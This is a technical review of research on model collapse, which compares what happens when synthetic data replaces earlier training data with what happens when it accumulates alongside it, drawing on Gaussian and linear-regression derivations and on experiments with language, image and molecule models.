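# Model collapse when synthetic data replaces real data and when it accumulates

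## How models come to be trained on the output of earlier models

Generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text or pictures. Those collections now include output from earlier generative models, and researchers have asked whether training on it ruins later models, an outcome they call model collapse. Much of their disagreement is about whether it matters if developers keep the old data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found irreversible defects in models trained indiscriminately on model output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reproduced the damage when each round of synthetic data replaced the previous data, and avoided it when they kept everything.

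### What a generative model learns and how it writes

A generative model estimates how likely different pieces of data are, then draws new pieces according to those likelihoods. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the aim as p_θ(x) ≈ p_data(x), where p_data is the unknown distribution behind the real data, p_θ is the model's estimate of it, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest case, the model is a bell curve, or Gaussian. Training computes the average and spread of some numbers, and generation draws new numbers from the fitted curve. Much of the theory of model collapse uses Gaussians because they allow exact calculations. Studies of images mostly use variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and rebuild it, or diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step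 by step.

A language model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that most of this text comes from the web. A common source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages. Developers filter out duplicates and poor pages, and add books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of text.

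The model uses the same probabilities to generate text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In a process called sampling, the software picks one of these words at random in proportion to its probability, appends it to the text and repeats.

Sampling from the raw probabilities works badly over a full vocabulary because there are so many improbable words that one is chosen often enough to produce a strange sentence. Developers therefore adjust the temperature, τ. The software divides the model's score for each token by τ, then converts the results into probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that"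 falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95, while "your" and "that" fall almost to zero.

Developers can also cut off unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes as truncating the long tail. With k = 2, the example keeps "all" and "the", at rescaled probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Nucleus or top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability (University of Washington, *Large Language Models* lecture). At a share of 0.9, the usual rule keeps three of the four words and drops "that".

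Low temperatures and tight cut-offs make text more readable but narrower than what the model learned. Xie and Hu point out that these settings remove rare content from a generated corpus, which may then become the next model's training set. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models only on stories generated by their predecessors, error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

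"Error" here means test loss, a model's average error on real data that was not in its training set. For language models the usual measure is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. The example model scores −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next word is "all", and 2.53 if it is "that". Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both measures, though perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

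The average test loss can hide a large increase in loss on rare data. If one token in a hundred belongs to a rare dialect and the loss on those tokens doubles from 3 to 6, the average rises by only 0.03. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, therefore distinguish the average error from tail risk, the error on low-probability data alone.

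### Accidental and deliberate synthetic data

Real data here means data that no generative model produced, and synthetic data means data sampled from a generative model. Synthetic data can enter a training set by accident. People post model output on the web, crawlers collect it with everything else, and nothing reliably marks it as synthetic. Shumailov and colleagues argue that if developers keep scraping the web, their models will inevitably learn from the output of earlier models. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) add in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that developers cannot reliably separate the two kinds of data, because detecting generated content remains an open problem.

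Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens that includes new synthetic data from other developers' open models and from in-house ones. Some of this data was generated from existing documents and some from a list of topics. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic question-answering, code review and code translation data, and reports that such data complements raw code, particularly for smaller models.

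A single corpus can combine both routes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. General web documents make up the largest part of the corpus, and the developers added substantial amounts of synthetic question-answer pairs. The newest data dates from March 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

The routes differ mainly in what the developer knows about the data. A developer who generates data deliberately knows which model wrote it and from what prompt, and can test or discard it before training. With crawled text, the developer usually knows none of this. The routes are also linked. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher" and then goes into use, producing text that may enter the pool for later models.

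### Four ways of treating the old data

Researchers study this feedback as a loop of generations. In each generation a model learns from a training set and then produces data for the next model. What happens to the data from earlier rounds defines four regimes:

- Replacement: each generation trains only on data from the model just before it, and all earlier data goes.
- Accumulation: each generation trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far.
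- Accumulation with subsampling: all data stays in a pool, but each generation trains on a random sample of fixed size from it.
- A pool with fresh real data: everything stays, and new real data arrives in every generation alongside the synthetic data.

This example starts with 1,000 real documents, and each model writes 1,000 synthetic ones. Generation 1 trains only on real data, following the numbering used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The subsample holds 1,000 documents, and in the last regime 1,000 new real documents arrive each generation. The resulting training sets are shown below.

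| Regime | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1,000 real | 1,000 synthetic | 1,000 synthetic |
| Accumulation | 1,000 real | 1,000 real, 1,000 synthetic | 1,000 real, 9,000 synthetic |
| Accumulation with subsampling | 1,000 real | about 500 real, 500 synthetic | about 100 real, 900 synthetic |
| Pool with fresh real data | 1,000 real | 2,000 real, 1,000 synthetic | 10,000 real, 9,000 synthetic |

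Under replacement, real text reaches the tenth model only through a chain of nine earlier models. Under accumulation, the real share has fallen to a tenth by then and will keep falling towards zero, but all 1,000 original documents remain in the training set. Under subsampling, the tenth model gets the same real share on average, but each original document has only a one in ten chance of being in the training set. With fresh data, the real share levels off near one half, but each new real batch makes up a smaller share of the pool as the pool grows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives the new batch's share as r/(n₀ + (u+1)(r+g)), where n₀ is the size of the initial pool, r and g are the real and generated documents added per round, and u counts rounds from zero. In the example, this share is a third at generation 2 and one nineteenth at generation 10.

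The names for these training loops vary between papers. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, call replacement the "full synthetic" cycle and also study an "expanding" cycle, in which fresh data can enter. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, describe an influential early scheme of three loops (fully synthetic, synthetic augmentation and fresh data). In the work that introduced this scheme, only the fresh data loop avoided degradation.

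None of these regimes accurately describes how companies build models. Replacement is the least plausible for web data because, as Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues observe in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), nobody deletes and regenerates the internet after each model. Briesch and colleagues justify studying it as the extreme case, where changes between generations are easiest to see. Accumulation better fits Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. But accumulation also requires a training set that grows forever, and in the example it is ten times larger by generation 10. Kazdan and colleagues introduced subsampling because they doubt that computing budgets will always keep up. Accumulation also assumes that people stop contributing new real data, which is too pessimistic.

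### What one generation can pass on to the next

A synthetic document carries forward the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues trace these mistakes to three sources and treat finite samples as the main one, an error that would disappear with infinitely many samples. Suppose one of the 1,000 real documents concerns a rare disease, and the first model learns perfectly that such documents come up once in a thousand. The chance that none of its 1,000 synthetic documents concern the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens under replacement, the next model has no training data on the disease and cannot recover it, whereas accumulation keeps the original document in the training set.

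A limited model family causes a different kind of error, which more data cannot fix. If the real data form two separate clusters and the model is a single bell curve, the best fit may put much of its probability in the gap between them, where hardly any real data lie. Shumailov and colleagues note that if this were the only source of error, it could arise only at the first generation, because later models would be fitted to data that came from a single bell curve, which a single bell curve can fit. A more flexible model family reduces the problem, but it can also lead a model to reproduce the noise in its predecessor's sample.

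The remaining source of error is imperfect training. The optimisation procedure has its own biases, and the objective it minimises may not quite match what the developer wants. A model can therefore be wrong even with unlimited data and a model family that contains the right answer.

Sampling settings add a further distortion. Suppose that in the four-word example each model learns the exact distribution of its training text, while developers always sample at a temperature of 0.5 and replace the data each time. The first model gives "that" a probability of 0.08, the second learns 0.02, and the third learns less than 0.001. So an ordinary setting used to improve quality can make a loop lose rare content, even when every model learns its training data perfectly.

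### Where researchers disagree

Researchers use "collapse" in several senses (Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers), so we specify the sense each time we use the word below. Diverging error means test loss that grows without limit over the generations. Bounded degradation means test loss that rises above its initial value but stays below a fixed limit. Tail loss means that rare content shrinks or disappears from a model's output, regardless of how the average changes.

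Researchers hold four positions on when synthetic data does such harm. Shumailov and colleagues hold that repeated training on model output first loses the tails of the original distribution and eventually produces a distribution that bears little resemblance to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply that this damage comes from discarding data, and that accumulating data keeps the error bounded. Kazdan and colleagues extended their results to further settings. Others argue that any constant share of synthetic data limits what a model can learn. Xie and Hu likewise conclude in their review that even a small proportion can cause collapse, by which they mean a general decline in performance. A fourth group argues that the outcome depends on how synthetic data is selected. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites work in which a verifier, meaning a person, program or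 model that accepts or rejects synthetic examples, prevented the decline.

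## The case that repeated training on model output destroys models

Two groups argued in 2023 that repeated training on model output destroys models. Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the final version in *Nature* in July 2024. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, which first appeared in July 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about image generators.

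Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of the distribution's tails "early collapse." In late collapse, the model's distribution hardly resembles the original and often has much less variance. They argue that collapse is inevitable even under almost ideal conditions, because finite samples alone are enough to cause it.

Alemohammad and colleagues argue that without enough fresh real data in every generation, the quality or diversity of the output will keep declining. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. Their co-author Richard Baraniuk says in Rice Magazine's *AI's Mad Loops* that the new models can become "irreparably corrupted" after even a few generations.

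The experiments behind these claims used models that are small and old by current standards, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Later researchers mainly object that most of the theory and the best-known experiments have synthetic data replace real data rather than accumulate alongside it.

### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

Shumailov and colleagues describe a general scheme in which each new dataset can mix output from the newest model, data from the previous generation and data from the original distribution. For their mathematical results, they set the last two shares to zero. The *Nature* article originally misprinted which shares were zero, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrected this.

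The simplest version of repeated training on model output starts with n numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A program fits a bell curve to them, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, throws the old ones away and repeats.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. Its estimate of the mean is the sample average, and its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from that sample average. This variance comes out slightly too low, because the sample average lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. On average it is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After t generations, the expected variance is therefore

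E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ².

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, so an average of about 37 percent remains after 100 generations. Most runs keep less, because a few runs with unusually large variance pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13 percent.

Larger samples slow the decline. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the standard deviation shrinks to zero after roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples in each generation. With a million samples, that would take about a million generations, far more than any developer will run. Sampling error matters more when there are few samples relative to what the model has to learn.

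If the program divides by n − 1 instead of n when it estimates the variance, the estimate is no longer biased downward, and the expected variance stays at σ² forever. Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues both proved that the variance in this unbiased version still falls to zero with probability 1.

Variance shrinks in a typical run because each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages one, and losses outweigh equal percentage gains. A variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends up at 75 percent of where it started. With n = 100 samples per generation, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations, though the average across all runs is unchanged. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes a similar point about the error of the variance estimate. Averaged over infinitely many runs, this error grows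 without limit, but the last model in a single run would produce data points almost identical to one another.

Shumailov and colleagues find the same outcome for data limited to a fixed set of values, such as words. If each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, chance eventually eliminates every value but one.

### How the mean drifts away

Each generation also gets the mean slightly wrong, and the next one starts from the wrong value. The average of n samples has a variance of σ_t²/n around the current mean. These errors add up to a random walk. In the unbiased version, the expected squared drift after t generations is

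E[(μ_t − μ)²] = tσ²/n.

With n = 100, the expected squared drift equals the original variance after 100 generations and is ten times as large after 1,000.

Shumailov and colleagues measure the damage with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the least cost of rearranging one distribution into another when cost rises with the square of the distance moved. For two bell curves it has a simple form:

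W₂² = (μ_t − μ)² + (σ_t − σ)².

On average, the first term grows without limit. The second term approaches σ² in any run where the spread vanishes, and its average never exceeds 2σ². The distance therefore diverges because the mean drifts, as Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude. (They mistakenly give the limit of the second term as zero, but this does not affect their conclusion.) The mean also accounts for two-thirds of the expected squared distance in the first generations, which Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, puts at about 1.5tσ²/n.

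Under maximum likelihood, the steps of the random walk shrink along with the expected variance, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ². The 37 percent figure and the unlimited growth therefore come from different versions of the loop.

| | Maximum likelihood (divide by n) | Unbiased (divide by n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected variance after t generations | (1 − 1/n)^t σ² | σ² |
| Expected squared drift of the mean | [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t] σ² | tσ²/n |
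| Variance and squared drift, n = 100, t = 100 | 0.37σ² and 0.63σ² | σ² and σ² |
| Variance and squared drift, n = 100, t = 1,000 | almost 0 and almost σ² | σ² and 10σ² |
| Variance in a single run | falls to zero | falls to zero |

Even in the unbiased version, the distance from the original grows without limit only when averaged over many runs. In a single run, the mean stops moving once the spread has vanished, so the loop ends with a narrow spike in the wrong place, a finite distance from the original. The average diverges because in rare runs the spread becomes very large before it vanishes.

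Depending on the fitting method, the variance can grow instead of shrinking, even as the data loses its original shape. Borji used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up, so each generation blurs the data a little more. After 30 generations, a mixture of two bell curves and a flat block had become a single hump. In a separate test on one bell curve, the variance grew over time.

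### Error that grows in proportion to the number of generations

*Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) analyses replacement in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. The first model estimates the weights from real examples. It then labels new real inputs with its own predictions plus random noise, and the next model learns from those synthetic labels.

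Suppose each model in the chain trains on T₀ examples with noise variance σ₀², and a final model trains on T examples with noise variance σ². After t rounds of synthetic labels, the final model's test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

E_t ≈ σ²d/(T − d) + tσ₀²d/(T₀ − d).

The first term is the error of a model trained on real data, and the second is inherited error, which grows in proportion to t. With 100 features, 1,100 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the error is 0.1 for a model trained on real labels, 0.2 after one synthetic round and 1.1 after ten. If the true signal also has a variance of 1, the model after ten rounds does worse than one that always predicts zero.

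Increasing the data at each generation helps more than giving only the final model more data, which reduces only the first error term. If the m-th dataset is m times as large as the first, the errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. After ten terms the sum is about 2.9, compared with 10 if the datasets stay the same size. Dohmatob and colleagues say that this does not avoid collapse, because it only offsets deterioration with extra data and training. They add that using the data from intermediate generations could in principle avoid collapse, but that this too would require more data.

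The steps of this random walk do not shrink as they do in the Gaussian loop, because every round adds the same amount of noise. *Context Collapse* (2026) derives the same linear growth and proves, under some further assumptions, that the error diverges with probability 1, not only on average. Regression is therefore a better example of diverging error than the Gaussian loop.

Linear growth in error can still be slow. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) derives linear growth for a different mathematical model, in which the final error is roughly T^(−c) + tT₀^(−c). Here t is the number of generations, T₀ is the amount of data used to train each earlier model, T is the amount used to train the final one, and c describes how quickly error falls as data increases. The second term, which is the error inherited from earlier models, dominates only when t is much larger than (T₀/T)^c. If the earlier models had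 far more data than the final one, even 25 generations would do little harm.

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that repeated training does damage even without label noise, when each model has fewer examples than weights to estimate. With half as many examples as weights and new inputs every round, each generation loses half of the remaining signal (measured by its squared size). The predictions shrink towards zero, so the error approaches a fixed limit. If every round reuses the same inputs, only the first round loses signal.

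### A language model fine-tuned on its own text

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. This lowered the model's perplexity on the test text from 115 to an average of 34. They did not train models from scratch, partly because of the carbon emissions.

To make the next training set, the researchers cut the original training text, wikitext2, into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process until they had nine generations trained on synthetic data. They ran the experiment five times.

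In the main version, Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original training data and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. They report losing some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The wording is ambiguous, but a rise of 20 to 28 points from the starting value of 34 fits their chart, whose scale runs from 35 to 60. Schaeffer and colleagues instead read the curves in the 2023 preprint as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. On either reading, the later models were clearly worse than the first but much better than the model before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues also say that the models could still learn some of the task.

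In the other version, every new generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data. The chart for these runs covers perplexities from 32 to 42, and Shumailov and colleagues call the degradation minor. This suggests that even a little of the original data helps a great deal, but these models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, which confounds the comparison.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. In one example, the prompt was a passage about building medieval church towers. The first model continued with architecture, though not very coherently. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

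Generated text often contains this kind of repetition, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether it caused the collapse. When they penalised repeated phrases during generation, the later models became even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The generation method probably contributed to the damage. The researchers used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once (here, five) and keeps the most probable. Like sampling at a low temperature, this makes the training data less varied. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from the sampling error that the Gaussian theory describes.

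### Three loops for image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues trained two image models from scratch, StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. StyleGAN2 generates photorealistic pictures. They tested three ways of supplying data to the later generations.

| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Main models | Result |
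|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Synthetic images from the model just before | StyleGAN2 on faces, diffusion model on digits | Distance from real images rises, diversity falls |
| Synthetic augmentation | The original real images plus synthetic images | Same models | Same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real samples plus synthetic samples from the model just before | Diffusion model on digits, Gaussian with 100 dimensions | Settles at a level set by the data mix |

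Their main score was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using features that an image-recognition network extracts. Lower scores are better. They also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

In the fully synthetic loop, faint cross-hatched marks on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. In another test, a different type of generator trained on digits kept getting worse over 100 generations, as measured by FID.

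Developers often adjust a generator to produce cleaner but less varied images. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this in their training loop, precision (image quality) improved, but recall (variety) fell even faster than without the adjustment. The digits stayed legible while the output shrank towards a single version of each digit. Image quality alone is therefore a poor guide to whether repeated training is degrading a model.

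The augmentation loop matters most for the later debate. For the faces, data accumulated, with each generation training on all 70,000 real photographs plus 70,000 synthetic images from each earlier model. FID still rose, and precision and recall still fell, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. For the digits, the main experiment kept only the newest synthetic images alongside the real ones. In a repeat of that experiment, keeping all the earlier synthetic images as well slowed the decline further but did not stop it.

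Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Their runs were too short to establish this, with about six generations in the face experiment and about ten in the digit experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues read the face curve as doubling by the fifth generation and then staying flat, which would mean the degradation is bounded.

The fresh data loop did not keep getting worse. With 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones per generation, the diffusion model reached about the same FID whether it started from 2,000 or 3,000 real images. The Gaussian simulations also showed that a modest amount of synthetic data can help, because it carries information from real data that earlier models were trained on, but that beyond a threshold it did harm. The threshold was lower when the generator favoured quality over variety, and the acceptable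 ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the supply of real data grew. Drawing synthetic samples from more of the past models also improved results, though with diminishing returns.

### The old web does not disappear

The main objection to this case, from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, is that data more plausibly accumulate, since earlier data remain on the web between training runs. The objection applies directly to the Gaussian theorem, the regression result, the fully synthetic loop and the main OPT-125M experiment. The caption to the opening diagram in the *Nature* article describes new data being added to the existing data, but the theorem and the main experiment discard the existing data.

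Shumailov and colleagues say that to sustain learning, developers must preserve access to the original data and keep obtaining new data that no language model wrote. They doubt that this will happen by itself, because nobody knows how to track generated text at scale. Developers who collected their data before language models came into wide use therefore have what the researchers call a "first mover advantage". One remedy they suggest is for the organisations that build and deploy these models to share information about where text came from.

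Alemohammad and colleagues kept the old data and still saw a decline. A later paper from the same group, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, makes a weaker claim. It accepts that accumulating data can stop the error from growing without limit, but calls this mitigation rather than prevention because the error levels off above that of the first model.

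## The case that keeping all earlier data prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on text, molecules and faces, without filtering the synthetic data, and proved an error bound for linear regression. In their experiments, collapse means that error worsens notably over the generations, and avoiding it means that error stays bounded. In their mathematical work, only diverging error counts as collapse. They therefore count it as success if the error levels off, even above the first model's error.

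### Language models trained on children's stories

The text experiments use TinyStories, a set of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from it, which made it practical to train many generations from scratch.

The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model generated a new dataset the size of TinyStories, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. They then trained the next model from random parameters. Most runs used a sampling temperature of 1.0 and a single pass through the data. The table gives test loss (cross-entropy), with a dash where the researchers list no figure.

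| Model and setting | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement | Generation 4, larger synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 | – |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 | 2.91 |
| The same, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
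| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

In every row, replacement raised the loss and accumulation lowered it slightly. Ten generations of replacement raised the GPT-2 model's perplexity from about 6 to about 18, or to about 19,000 at the lower temperature. The writing also got worse, and by the eighth generation of replacement the largest Llama model was producing words such as "possibilitant".

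Part of the gap could come from dataset size, because by generation 4 the accumulated pool is four times as large as the replaced dataset. To test this, the researchers used the newest model to generate a purely synthetic dataset as large as the pool. With this larger dataset, the GPT-2 model's loss was 2.18, compared with 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Size accounts for about a third of the gap, and the rest comes from keeping older data. The runs on a fifth of the stories showed the same split. The researchers also varied how long the first model trained, to check whether a poor first batch of synthetic stories had caused the damage, and found no real difference.

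A single pass leaves these models undertrained, so the slight fall in loss under accumulation may come from the extra training rather than from anything new in the synthetic stories. On a fifth of the stories, one pass gave a loss of 2.56, and three passes over the same stories gave 1.99. One pass over the accumulated pool at generation 4 gave 2.28, a smaller improvement than the three passes gave, despite more training.

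GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment, including the test stories, is itself the output of larger models. This matters little for comparing replacement with accumulation, which only requires a fixed target. But it limits how far the result extends, because simple stories for young children contain far fewer rare words and facts than human text on the web. The listed losses for accumulation also stop at generation 4, which is too early to rule out a slow rise later.

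### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, starting with 40,000 examples. Over eight generations, test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then hardly rose further, so even replacement seemed to cause limited degradation in this run rather than error that keeps growing.

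The face experiment is the least favourable to the researchers' case. They trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face images, and each generation produced another 163,000 images. When these replaced the earlier data, the error rose quickly until every generated face looked much the same. When they were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, but much more slowly. The researchers describe this as both avoiding collapse and slowing it, but "slowing" is more accurate.

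The faces generated under accumulation still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still represent these rare features, since it accurately reconstructed glasses and hats when given test photographs of people wearing them.

Test loss can miss this kind of tail loss in language models too. Suppose a quarter of an accumulated pool is real, and a model learns the pool perfectly. The model then gives every real story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of real stories would. Its loss on a 200-token story is therefore higher by at most ln 4, or 1.39, which is about 0.007 per token. Yet three quarters of what the model writes could come from a much narrower distribution. This may be why accumulation gave almost the same loss at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1.0.

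*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, was fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data and tested on school mathematics problems. The results suggest that such training can strengthen skills the model already has while weakening those it has barely learned.

### Why the noise adds up to a fixed limit

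Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof uses the regression setting in which Dohmatob and colleagues found linear growth under replacement. The real data has T examples with d input features each, and the label noise has variance σ². Under accumulation, each generation fits the weights to the pool by least squares, then adds a batch of its own noisy labels for the same T inputs.

Write w* for the true weights and w_k for the estimate in generation k. Let e_k be the error that the noise in batch k would cause if a model trained on that batch alone. All batches share the same inputs, so the least-squares fit to the pool is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first k − 1 batches average to w_{k−1}. The new batch got its labels from w_{k−1}, so on its own it gives w_{k−1} + e_k. The new estimate is therefore

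w_k = ((k − 1)/k) w_{k−1} + (1/k)(w_{k−1} + e_k) = w_{k−1} + e_k/k.

Since w_1 = w* + e_1, it follows that

w_k = w* + e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3 + … + e_k/k.

In other words, batch k makes up 1/k of the pool when it arrives, so only 1/k of its error passes into the estimate. The errors of different batches are independent of one another, so their expected squares add up. If the features are independent with variance 1, each e has an expected squared size of σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the expected test error (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

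E_k = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays below 1.645 times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

Under replacement, nothing dilutes the new errors, so each passes on in full and the bracket becomes k. For the control with a larger, purely synthetic dataset, the bracket falls in between. It is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, already seen for growing datasets, which has no upper limit but grows only about as fast as the logarithm of k.

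For example, with 100 features, 1,101 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

| Generation | Replacement | Larger, purely synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

Under accumulation, about 85 percent of the error's total rise happens by generation 10. The table also shows that synthetic data never helps in this setting. A developer who trained only on the original batch would keep an error of 0.1.

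### Errors that do not average out

The proof covers random noise, which points in a different direction each time, but generators also make systematic errors. An autoencoder may blur every picture, for example, and a low temperature always favours common words. Suppose each model's output is off from what the model learned by the same amount b, in the same direction. By the same averaging, batch k now shifts the estimate by b/k. These shifts add up to about 1.9b by generation 10 and 6.5b by generation 1,000, compared with 9b and 999b under replacement. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. The slow rise in the face experiment fits this pattern, but does not prove that systematic error caused it.

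Systematic errors might also explain the main contrary result. Martínez and Hernández (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, found that image quality fell as more generated data entered the training set, and called their results preliminary. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that performance in that study deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they note that the study used a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, and that collapse seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool already held.

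At that rate of growth, each new batch makes up two-thirds of the enlarged pool. Random noise would still do little harm, because the batches keep getting larger and their sampling errors smaller. If the model is represented by an average of the data, the total error from noise stays below 4/3 of the first generation's. A systematic error, however, would shift the estimate by two-thirds of b in every generation, so it would grow linearly, at two-thirds of the rate under replacement. Keeping old data therefore gives little protection against systematic errors if new synthetic data keeps outnumbering it.

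A follow-up study, *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (Martínez, 2023), also found that the quality and diversity of generated images can degrade over time. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, this study switched from accumulating data to replacing it, so its findings are not evidence against accumulation.

### Extending the bound to other models

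A bound for linear regression might not apply to other models. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same factor holds for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma. Their densities have the form

p(y | η) = exp(η·S(y) − A(η)) h(y),

where η is the parameter, S(y) is a fixed summary of the data, A(η) makes the total probability equal one, and h(y) does not depend on the parameter. Input features may influence η, as in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The estimation method must also be one whose error is approximately an average of separate contributions from the data points. Maximum likelihood qualifies under standard conditions.

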